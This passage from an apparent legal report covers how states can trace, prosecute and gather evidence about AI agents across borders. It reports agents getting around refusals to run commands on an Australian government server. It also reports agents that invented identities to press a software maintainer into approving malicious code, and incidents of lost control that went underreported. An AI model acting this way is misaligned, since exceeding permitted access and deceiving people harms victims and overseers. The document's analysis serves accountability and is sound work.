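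China wants other countries to adopt its standard. 王 and 夏 report that an English version is public, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that China plans to promote the standard in Southeast Asia. A common format would let software in many countries read the same codes, but it would not oblige any government to identify an agent's owner.

### The privacy objection

Authorities can use a register of agents' owners to find dissidents as well as fraudsters. Ordinary users also have reason to be cautious, because any platform that learns who is behind an agent can exploit or leak that information. Commercial identity systems usually tie each agent to a person or company that the platform knows.

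He and his colleagues designed the split to address this. Shops and platforms store no names, so they have none to sell or lose. A thief who breaks into one agency gets records of either people or agents, but can't tell which agent belongs to whom. This is a real improvement on keeping everything in a single database.

The system does not protect anyone from a government that can give orders to both agencies, and He and colleagues concede that China's government can do this. It also does not notify the person traced. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check whether traces were proper. The Center can also see all the agents that one person has linked, and can cut them off at the request of authorized government agencies.

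A cryptographic version, in which several keyholders must cooperate before anyone learns a name, would resist abuse better. He and colleagues admit this, but object that it would require rebuilding the national identity service and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. They decline to judge whether Chinese courts restrain the tracing power. The split therefore gives people considerable protection from companies but very little from the state.

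Anonymity also weakens private enforcement. A platform can ban an agent but not its anonymous owner, who can link a new agent and return.

### When a registered agent hands work to an unregistered one

Agents often pass work to other agents. In the Chinese design, sub-agents that share a connector also share the parent's key, so a trace leads to the right owner (thin identity) but does not show which agent acted (thick identity).

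An unregistered agent from outside is a bigger problem. Suppose a registered agent hires one to collect data, and the hired agent breaks into a database. If the registered agent makes the calls itself, the records point to its owner. If the unregistered agent makes them, services that demand proof will refuse it, and the others will have no identifier to record. Tracing the owner then depends on whether the registered agent logged whom it hired.

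China's guidance would prevent this if everyone followed it, because the two agents would have to authenticate each other before interacting. But an operator who wants to be able to deny involvement will not follow it. In an A-corp, whatever a subordinate AI does under the certificate counts as the company's act, but this rule doesn't cover what the AI does without the certificate.

A better remedy may be to hold the registered owner responsible for whatever their agent delegates. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, as an open question, including for whoever is responsible for an agent that directs a swarm. Such a rule would give honest owners a reason to hire only registered agents and keep logs. It would do little to stop an owner from copying the agent's software and memory to another machine and running the copy unregistered. Chaffer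 and colleagues call this identity shedding, since the agent keeps its abilities and money but loses its liabilities. They propose non-transferable credentials, but an operator who sheds an identity has no wish to transfer the old credential, and the new copy can still use any service that does not require one.

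## OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In September 2026, OpenAI told Australia that an AI agent it ran had got into an Australian government server three months earlier. OpenAI admitted its part, does business in Australia and is based in an allied country, so a register of agents could hardly have given the authorities a better starting point. Even so, Australia responded with reviews, a parliamentary hearing and plans for new laws, while it was California's government that took OpenAI to court over its agents.

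### How Australia found out

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the safeguards its public models usually have.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Canberra time. It was still June 18 in California, the date the prime minister has used.

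OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on September 10, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff, who checked that inbox once a day, found the message on the afternoon of September 11 and confirmed the flaw on September 15. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's reporting, the agency informed Australia's signals intelligence service the same day but did not contact OpenAI until September 22.

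The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The released messages show that by then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might go public first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on September 23 (September 24 in Australia).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on October 6 that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day, so few victims could do that work themselves, even if they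 had the data.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had run commands on the server by submitting them through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government also said that no personal information had been accessed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

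Albanese at first warned that three other government websites "may be impacted", Reuters reported in *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five federal and state sites.

Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site's code pointed visitors to an address on the server that required no login. Albanese, however, had said that the agent found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs. The article appeared on September 25, before the text of OpenAI's email was widely known. Following a link does not easily explain a new file on somebody else's server, but the missing login still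 matters in law.

### Could Australia prosecute the company?

Australia's federal Criminal Code reaches this kind of conduct. Section 476.3 gives the computer offenses a form of "extended geographical jurisdiction" set out in section 15.1. This jurisdiction covers people of any nationality who act entirely abroad, if a result of their conduct occurs in Australia. The provision codifies the effects doctrine. A foreign defendant has a defense if the country where they acted has no corresponding offense, but the United States has such an offense. Australia's attorney-general must consent to the prosecution.

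Section 478.1 is the most relevant offense. A person commits it by intentionally causing access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Data is "restricted" only if an access control system protects it, so the prosecution would have a serious problem if the data was at an address that required no login.

The law firm Sparke Helmore also points to section 477.2, on unauthorized modification of data, which carries up to ten years in prison. The agent's test file probably counts as a modification because adding data is enough. But the offender must also know that the modification is unauthorized and be at least reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. Nothing published suggests that the small test file had any of these effects.

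Causation is much easier to prove than intention and knowledge. Under section 476.2, people cause access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff set the agent running. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor has to prove the intention and knowledge of the person or company that deployed it.

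The Code does have an unusually broad rule for companies. Under section 12.3, a court attributes intention or knowledge to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove this in four ways:

- The board intentionally or knowingly did the act, or authorized or permitted it.
- A senior manager did so, unless the company shows that it exercised due diligence to prevent it.
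- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach of the law.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

The last two do not require a prosecutor to find an individual who wanted the agent to enter the portal. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI gave unsafeguarded agents access to the internet and tolerated what followed. California's November complaint would help if its allegations are true. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That would put the first warnings around the end of May, about three weeks before the agent got into the Medicare portal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes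 growth", which is close to the Australian test.

OpenAI would probably answer that carelessness about containing agents is different from tolerating unauthorized access to restricted data. On the known facts, this is probably the better argument. Section 478.1 does not punish negligence, and weak supervision looks more like negligence than permission to commit an offense. But courts have seldom applied the culture provisions, so neither side could be confident.

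A conviction might not cost OpenAI much either. In June 2026, the maximum corporate fine for one offense under section 478.1 was about A$200,000, under the usual formula for converting prison terms into fines. That is less than a third of what OpenAI said it was spending each day on its review.

In late September, the government said it would pursue criminal charges if possible but had not yet determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Martin described a referral to the Australian Federal Police as only a possibility. On October 6, the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law.

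### Extradition

Countries extradite people, not companies, so Australia would have to charge a particular engineer or executive before it could use extradition. It could not use the company's culture to prove what that person intended or knew. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to get into the portal.

The extradition treaty between Australia and the United States also requires that the offense be punishable in both countries by more than one year in prison. The Australian offense qualifies, but the basic American offense of obtaining information from a computer without authorization carries at most one year. The maximum is higher if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Totals that anyone can download and a list of file names are probably not worth that much, but a prosecutor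 could argue that OpenAI acted for financial gain because it was developing its models for profit.

Australia would not need extradition if the person it wanted came there, just as Turkey did not need it once the French officer of the *Lotus* landed in Constantinople. OpenAI's executives do visit Australia; Kwon flew from the United States to attend the October hearing, though no authority has accused him of an offense.

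### Civil and privacy claims

Since June 2025, individuals in Australia have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy that were intentional or reckless. Sparke Helmore warn that individuals may be unable to get evidence of what an AI company did. In the Medicare case, apparently nobody could sue, because the agent saw no personal information. The Privacy Act's duty to keep information secure would not help either, because it falls on organizations that hold personal information. In a worse breach of the same portal, it would have applied to Services Australia.

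The Australian government could sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the server. An Australian court can usually hear a claim over damage suffered in Australia, and a treaty on serving court papers abroad covers both countries. If OpenAI refused to pay, Australia could seek to seize the company's Australian assets or ask a California court to recognize the judgment. California's law on foreign judgments generally covers awards of compensation but excludes fines, so Australia would find damages easier to collect than a criminal penalty.

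The amount at stake may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and Australian courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The government would also have to explain in court why its server accepted the agent's instructions.

### Pressure without a court order

Australia obtained most of OpenAI's cooperation without using any of these powers. By September 29, less than a week after the announcement, the company had apologized and promised an Australian task force. It also offered to fund government work with credits from a $1 billion program for protecting essential services. A week later it told the parliamentary committee that it would welcome a duty to report such incidents. Albanese called the company "constructive and open".

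OpenAI had good commercial reasons to cooperate. It has Australian customers, and in 2025 it announced an office in Sydney. Reuters reports that in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry that same September, it had asked Australia to reconsider a ban on training models on the country's creative works. The government was also drafting rules for the whole industry. Before the breach became public, Albanese had promised to legislate on AI early in 2027, including rules on where data centers could be built, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*. Information Age reports that the breach strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law.

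The government could put more pressure on OpenAI by excluding it from public contracts or setting safety conditions for market access. But Australia also wants investment and cybersecurity help from AI companies, and it would risk losing both if it carried out such threats. Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi argued that these companies would not take taskforce investigations seriously and "will respond to strength". She called for a halt to data center construction until suitable AI rules were in place.

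This kind of pressure works only on companies that want something from Australia. An operator that has no customers there and wants none could ignore an invitation to a hearing. It could also have kept quiet about the breach.

### California, Alabama and the Federal Trade Commission

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. California can argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" without showing that anyone wanted it, which avoids much of the difficulty with criminal intent. The state seeks an injunction, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI objects that the suit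 singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Other American authorities have begun by demanding information. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

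California has practical advantages over Australia at every stage of a case.

| Step | Australia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serving papers | Usually through a treaty procedure, unless a local subsidiary is the right defendant | Delivery to the company or its representative in the state |
| Getting documents | OpenAI's cooperation, or a request that works across borders | A subpoena, which a local court can enforce |
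| Questioning staff | Voluntary, unless they are in Australia | Under oath, by court order if necessary |
| Changing how OpenAI tests agents | An order that Australia can enforce only through OpenAI's interests there | An injunction, with penalties for the company and managers who disobey |
| Collecting money | Australian assets, or a second case in the United States | Assets in the state |

Alabama is somewhere in between. It cannot send its own officers into OpenAI's headquarters, but the US Constitution requires California's courts to respect a final judgment from an Alabama court, a guarantee that Australia lacks.

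A company may not cooperate even with a nearby government. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. But the state can take such a dispute to a judge with power over the company. California also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents.

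### Do foreign victims benefit?

The most immediate benefit for Australia is information. Once California published its complaint, Australian officials could read about the warnings OpenAI allegedly missed and compare their dates with that of the Medicare breach. The complaint contains only allegations, but Australian investigators can use it to work out what to ask for.

An injunction could help foreigners even more, because agents that OpenAI contains properly in California cannot break into servers in Australia. But this benefit would be a by-product, since California will decide what to ask for and when to settle, and Australia has no right to be consulted.

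Foreign victims are unlikely to receive much money from these cases. Civil penalties go to American public authorities. Restitution generally returns what a defendant took from its victims, and OpenAI took no money from Services Australia. The FTC has broader statutory powers. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets it gather evidence for some foreign investigators and act against unfair or deceptive practices that involve significant conduct in the United States, even when the victims are abroad. The Act expressly mentions restitution for foreign victims, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds under the provision it had most often used to win them in court. A government agency whose statistics server was breached is also an unusual victim for a consumer protection case.

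Australia could bring its own lawsuit in the United States. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that India, Iran and the Philippines could sue the drug company Pfizer under American antitrust law, accepting that foreign governments could bring such claims. As a claimant in California, Australia would have the same access to documents and witnesses as any other party. It would still need a suitable legal claim, since the federal hacking statute requires intentional access in civil suits too. A negligence claim might avoid that problem, but Australia would have to prove a loss that the court would compensate.

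### When the operator is a government

All of this assumes that the operator is a private company. But in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was the operator of some agents that behaved badly. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents cybersecurity challenges, deliberately allowed them onto the internet, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

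In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Seventeen came from agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent invented identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

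AISI noticed data leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. It contacted those affected, including GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI has found no resulting harm, so there may be no claim worth bringing. If an agent had succeeded, victims abroad would have faced state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot try another state for its official acts.

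In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from lawsuits unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, which courts identify by asking whether a private business could do the same thing. Private companies rent computers and test AI models, so a victim could argue that AISI was acting like one. But the claim has to be based on the commercial activity, and breaking into somebody's software is not ordinary trade. GitHub would probably have a better case than the maintainer because it could sue under its terms of service, a commercial agreement.

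Another exception covers injury and damage to property, but it is narrow when the wrongdoer acts remotely. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim by an American citizen in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his home computer with spyware. The judges held that the exception applies only if the whole wrong occurs in the United States, and that part of this one had occurred abroad. On that reasoning, immunity would cover an agent that British officials launched on British servers, even if all its victims were American. The English Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024 and allowed two dissidents to proceed with a claim that Bahrain had hacked their computers in Britain.

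If the British government had run the agent, Australia's own immunity law would also have prevented a damages claim over the Medicare portal. The relevant exception covers death, personal injury and damage to tangible property, and file names and program settings are not tangible. Australia would have had to protest to the British government and negotiate.

Even a successful claimant would struggle to collect, because courts generally cannot seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes. Victims might prefer to sue Anthropic or OpenAI, which have no immunity of their own, but neither company was running the agents. Their best chance may be in the English courts. State immunity protects Britain only abroad, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue British government departments for many of the wrongs for which they could sue a private employer.

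## The Microsoft Ireland warrant and evidence held abroad

Investigators often need records from other people's computers, which may be in another country, before they can prosecute or sue whoever ran an AI agent. Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2025) reports that over half of criminal investigations include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, and that the location of the evidence may be unknown. American law on such requests developed largely from a dispute over an email account stored in Dublin.

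### One mailbox in Dublin

In December 2013, James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause that somebody was using it for drug trafficking. He acted under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how American authorities get customers' messages and records from service providers. The authorities served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State.

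Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in a Dublin data center run by a subsidiary. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Microsoft's system had assigned the emails to Dublin based on the country the customer gave when signing up, which nobody checked. Microsoft's staff in the United States could have retrieved the emails with a program that collects data from any of the company's servers.

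Both sides accepted that Congress had not meant these warrants to apply abroad, so the case depended on where the search would take place. The government said it would take place in the United States. It argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which requires a company to hand over anything it controls, wherever that is stored, and that no American officer would go to Ireland. Francis agreed, treating the place where the government would read the emails as the place where it would seize them.

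Microsoft replied that Congress had used the word "warrant", and that American warrants traditionally authorize searches only on American territory. It also distinguished its own business records from emails it stored for customers. The two sides agreed to a contempt finding so that Microsoft could appeal.

In July 2016, the appeals court ruled for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney reasoned that the Act mainly protects privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft, acting for the government, obtained the emails. That place was Dublin, regardless of who the customer was or where they lived.

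Lynch (2016), the third judge on the panel, accepted this result without much enthusiasm. He thought the government's arguments were stronger than the majority had allowed, and urged Congress to revise "a badly outdated statute". He thought one could argue at least as persuasively that the invasion of privacy happens where the customer lives. His doubts seem justified, because the majority's rule made the reach of an American warrant depend on an unverified answer in a sign-up form. A drug dealer in Ohio could have shielded his emails from a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

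The United States could still have sought the emails through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence for it. Ireland told the court that it would consider such a request quickly. The United States knew which country to ask, and the emails were likely to stay there.

### Google's data had no fixed address

In February 2017, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania faced the same question about data that did not stay in one place. *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter, 2017) concerned two warrants, one in a fraud case and the other in a case about stolen trade secrets. The suspects and the people they had exchanged the data with lived in the United States. Google had routinely complied with such warrants until the Microsoft ruling, after which it produced only data it could confirm was on American servers.

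Google's network split some files into pieces, called shards, and stored them in several countries. It also moved data automatically to improve performance, so a file could change countries between the day investigators applied for a warrant and the day they served it. Only one team at Google could retrieve users' messages for the authorities, and everyone on that team worked in the United States.

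Rueter accepted for the sake of argument that the Act is about privacy, but he disagreed about where the invasion happens. He reasoned that copying a file to California is not a seizure, because a seizure interferes with somebody's possession of a thing and the customer still has the file. He relied partly on a Supreme Court case holding that a policeman who wrote down the serial numbers of a stereo he suspected was stolen had not seized it. Google also already moved its customers' data between countries without telling them. The search would happen only when an FBI agent read the copy in Pennsylvania.

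He also explained why mutual legal assistance could not work here. The prosecutors had said the data might be in Finland or Singapore one day and in Chile or Belgium the next, so they did not know which country to ask. Even if they had guessed right, the local police might have found only a single unreadable shard, and no Google employee in that country could have retrieved the rest.

Judge Juan Sánchez upheld the decision later that year, in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*. In another case from the same period, *In re Search of Info. Associated With Accounts*, the court heard that Google's system also moved data in and out of countries whose laws forbid companies to hand over data stored there. Those laws were meant to give each country control over the data on its territory, but they could hardly do so if Google's system automatically moved the data abroad.

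### Which case does a distributed agent resemble?

The Microsoft majority assumed in a footnote that even messages in the cloud "have a discernible physical location". That was true of the mailbox in Dublin, but it is much less true of a distributed agent, which may be running in another country by the time the country where it was first located answers a request for assistance.

A rule based on the data's location would also let the operator choose which states could get the evidence. Rueter's approach avoids this by using the location of the people who retrieve and read the data.

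But a single company could put Google's shards back together, which may not be true of an agent's parts. In the invented bank fraud, the compute provider in country B has records of what the agent did on that provider's machines and nothing from the provider in C. Investigators would need an order for each business and would have to piece the records together themselves. Only the operator can reassemble the agent's activity the way Google's staff could reassemble a customer's files.

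The Pennsylvania cases were also American in almost every respect except the location of the servers. An American court would have much less reason to treat the search as domestic if the operator and victims were foreign.

### The CLOUD Act and the control test

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018 but never decided where the search took place. In March, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which both Microsoft and the Justice Department supported. The government obtained a new warrant under it, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

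The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* now requires a provider to preserve or disclose customers' data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) explains that this test replaces location as the deciding factor.

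The phrase comes from older American rules on evidence, and courts have read it in two ways. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can do so in practice. Microsoft met both tests for the data in Dublin. A harder case would be an American parent company whose foreign subsidiary runs its own data center and has locked the parent's engineers out. As the subsidiary's owner, the parent might still have the right to demand the data but be unable to retrieve it.

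A company's control over evidence does not help American investigators if American courts have no power over the company. A compute provider with no business in the United States can ignore an American warrant, just as Datalink ignored the Canadian courts.

### When foreign law forbids disclosure

A provider that obeys an American warrant may break another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives it a limited right to object, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order for the contents of messages. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the foreign law.

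The court may grant the request only if disclosure would break that law and the interests of justice favor the provider. It weighs, among other things, how important the evidence is, what penalties the provider would face, and whether investigators could get the evidence in time another way. While the request is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over.

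The right applies only to the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act and give providers similar rights. For the laws of other countries, providers depend on older case law, which has not been especially favorable to them. In 1968, the court that later ruled for Microsoft made a New York bank produce records held in Frankfurt, although the bank feared that its German customers would sue.

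### How agreements under the CLOUD Act work

The Act also helps foreign investigators. American law generally stops providers in the United States from giving the contents of customers' messages directly to a foreign government, but an agreement under the Act lifts this restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) notes that the American government does not need to review each request made under an agreement.

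The agreement with Australia has been in force since January 31, 2024. An Australian authority issues an order under Australian law. A designated office then certifies that the order complies with the agreement and sends it directly to the American company. The company can raise objections first with that office and then with the US Justice Department, which can declare that the agreement does not cover the order.

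In return, Australia accepts several limits. The *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021) restricts orders to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each order must identify a specific account, person or device and be open to review by a court or other independent authority. Australia may not use an order to gather information for the American government.

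### Could Australia get OpenAI's logs?

If the Australian police wanted OpenAI's records of the agent that got into the Medicare statistics portal, an order under the agreement would face three problems.

Unauthorized access carries a maximum sentence of two years, which is below the agreement's minimum. Unauthorized modification carries up to ten years and would qualify, but it is harder to prove here.

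The bar on targeting Americans is a bigger obstacle. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires every agreement to forbid intentional targeting of "a United States person", which it defines to include a company incorporated in the United States. That covers OpenAI. The two governments could not have negotiated this condition away, because Congress wrote it into the law. Australia also may not target a foreigner's account to learn about OpenAI.

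The third problem is that the agreement covers only data a company holds as a provider of services to the public. This includes a customer's saved conversations but not the logs of an agent that OpenAI ran for its own research, because OpenAI was not storing those logs for a user.

Australia would therefore have to go back to mutual legal assistance, which the agreement expressly leaves open. The bar applies here because OpenAI operated the agent and so would be the investigators' target. An American company can still receive an order that targets someone the bar doesn't cover. If a fraudster in Indonesia had run the agent through an ordinary OpenAI account, Australia could have sent an order for the fraudster's data directly to OpenAI.

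Before sending an order, Australia must make reasonable efforts to establish that the person behind the account is neither American nor in the United States. This is difficult when an anonymous agent uses the account, because the police may want the data to find out who that person is.

A separate procedure for subscriber information partly solves this. Australian authorities can ask an American provider directly for a customer's name, network addresses, session times and means of payment. The request must relate to a crime, but the three-year minimum does not apply, and the bar on targeting Americans, as worded, covers only orders for other kinds of data. Police who know which rented server was used to attack a hospital can therefore ask who paid for the server.

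For the Medicare logs, the police would send their request through the Australian government to the Justice Department in Washington. An American prosecutor would then use a court's authority to demand the records from OpenAI and send them back by the same route. InnovationAus, a trade publication, reported that Australian requests could take up to 24 months before the agreement. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States averaged about ten months. The Medicare request might be quicker than most because it would seek a company's own records, which are easier to obtain than private emails.

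Evidence could disappear in the meantime. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both countries have joined, lets one member ask another to have data preserved while it prepares a formal request. American law also requires service providers to preserve existing records for 90 days when the authorities ask, and for another 90 if they ask again, but the combined 180 days is much shorter than 24 months.

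OpenAI could also give Australia the logs voluntarily. The American ban on disclosure protects customers' communications and does not stop a company from sharing records of its own research. This would be by far the fastest route, but Australia would get only what OpenAI chose to give it.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The European Union has gone further among its own members. Since August 18, 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state order a provider established or represented in another to hand over data. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) points out that, as under the CLOUD Act, where the data is stored is not decisive.

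There are two kinds of order. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, a production order gives the provider 10 days to hand over the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. A preservation order makes it keep the data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Orders that only identify a user are available for any crime. Orders for the contents of messages normally require an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years, except for hacking and some other computer crimes. An offense with a two-year maximum, like Australia's, would therefore be enough in the EU.

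The most useful part for reaching foreign companies may be the duty to have an address in the EU. Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) explains that a provider without a branch in the EU must appoint a representative there to receive orders. Under Germany's implementing law, a company that starts offering services in the EU now has six months to appoint one. Legislators have in effect created a means of enforcement where none existed. A provider that ignores orders risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

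The duty applies only to companies that offer services in the EU. This requires a substantial connection to the EU, such as having many users there or aiming marketing at them. A compute provider in Asia does not have that connection merely because an agent on its machines defrauds people in Germany. A small provider that breaches the duty may also have no representative to receive the order and no European assets to cover the fine.

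Large American providers, by contrast, are easy to reach, but American law may forbid them to comply. The EU and the United States opened talks in 2019 on an agreement to remove the conflict, but had not concluded one when the EU adopted the Regulation in 2023. A provider can object that an order would make it break a foreign law, and a court in the issuing state then decides whether to uphold the order.

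Experience so far is limited. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* (2026) counts 26 participating states, since Denmark has an opt-out. Many were not ready. In March, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the rules on representatives, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states on the day the orders became available.

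Authorities had begun issuing orders by September 25, and providers had to answer them even where national laws were unfinished, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Ireland, whose territory once kept the Microsoft emails from American prosecutors, is now likely to do much of the work, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

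### The Budapest protocol and the UN convention

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let authorities ask providers in other member countries directly for subscriber information, and would speed up assistance between those countries in emergencies. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. By the end of 2023 it had two, from Serbia and Japan.

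The UN Convention against Cybercrime could have a wider membership. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The convention would require members to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that governments could use the convention against critics. A member can refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

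Neither treaty would help much when an operator's government refuses to cooperate. In the invented case, the UN convention might at least give country E a formal way to ask country D for evidence, if both joined.

### Do these laws cover agents?

Legislators wrote these laws with email and cloud storage in mind. Most of the definitions are broad enough to cover the businesses that agents depend on, but there are gaps.

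| Business or data | US Stored Communications Act | US–Australia agreement | EU e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm renting processors to the public | Covered | Covered | Probably, if it also stores customers' data |
| Company hosting a model for customers | Probably covered | Covered | Probably, if it saves conversations; doubtful if it stores nothing |
| A customer's prompts and agent memory | Mostly covered | Covered, unless the target is American or in the US | Covered if a covered provider stores them |
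| Weights a customer has uploaded | Probably covered | Covered, with the same exception | Probably covered |
| A developer's own weights and test logs | Not covered, but a subpoena can reach them | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A 1986 American law covers businesses that offer the public "storage or computer processing services", which closely fits firms that rent out processors. Its wording also fits a chatbot's replies quite well, since it includes material that a computer creates by processing what a customer sent. However, the relevant provision protects content that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer. A model host whose terms let it train new models on customers' conversations may not meet that condition, and prosecutors and defense lawyers could then argue about which procedure applies.

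The European definition is narrower, which matters for agents. Apart from communications and domain name services, it covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A company that receives a prompt, runs a model and deletes everything a second later may fall outside it. An order to such a company would achieve little anyway, because these laws reach only existing records. The American duty to preserve evidence applies to what a provider already has and does not oblige it to start keeping logs.

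Weights are rarely the best evidence. If the operator has downloaded a popular open-weight model, the file is identical to thousands of other copies and doesn't help identify who is using it. Weights that the operator has trained further may reveal more, for example if the extra training was on fraud scripts. An agent's memory and the provider's payment records are usually much more useful for attribution.

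### Can investigators use these powers to stop an agent?

Production and preservation orders generally do not stop an agent from running. A production order gives investigators a copy of the data, and a preservation order keeps the provider from deleting it. In the Google case, Rueter allowed the FBI to have the files partly because copying them would not interfere with the customer's use of them. Likewise, an operator can keep using an agent's memory after the police copy it.

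To shut the agent down, authorities need a different power, such as an injunction or a warrant to seize the server. They can also ask the compute provider to close the account under its terms of service. Most providers would probably agree if the agent were stealing people's savings, but the request would not legally require them to.

Evidence can still make stopping the agent easier. A provider's records may show which card pays for the servers, and the agent's memory may contain its passwords and the address of a backup server in another country. With that information, the authorities could try to close both server accounts at once, before the agent could restart elsewhere. They would have to keep their first request secret, since an operator who learned of it could move the agent before the accounts were closed.

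## Data localization in India and Russia

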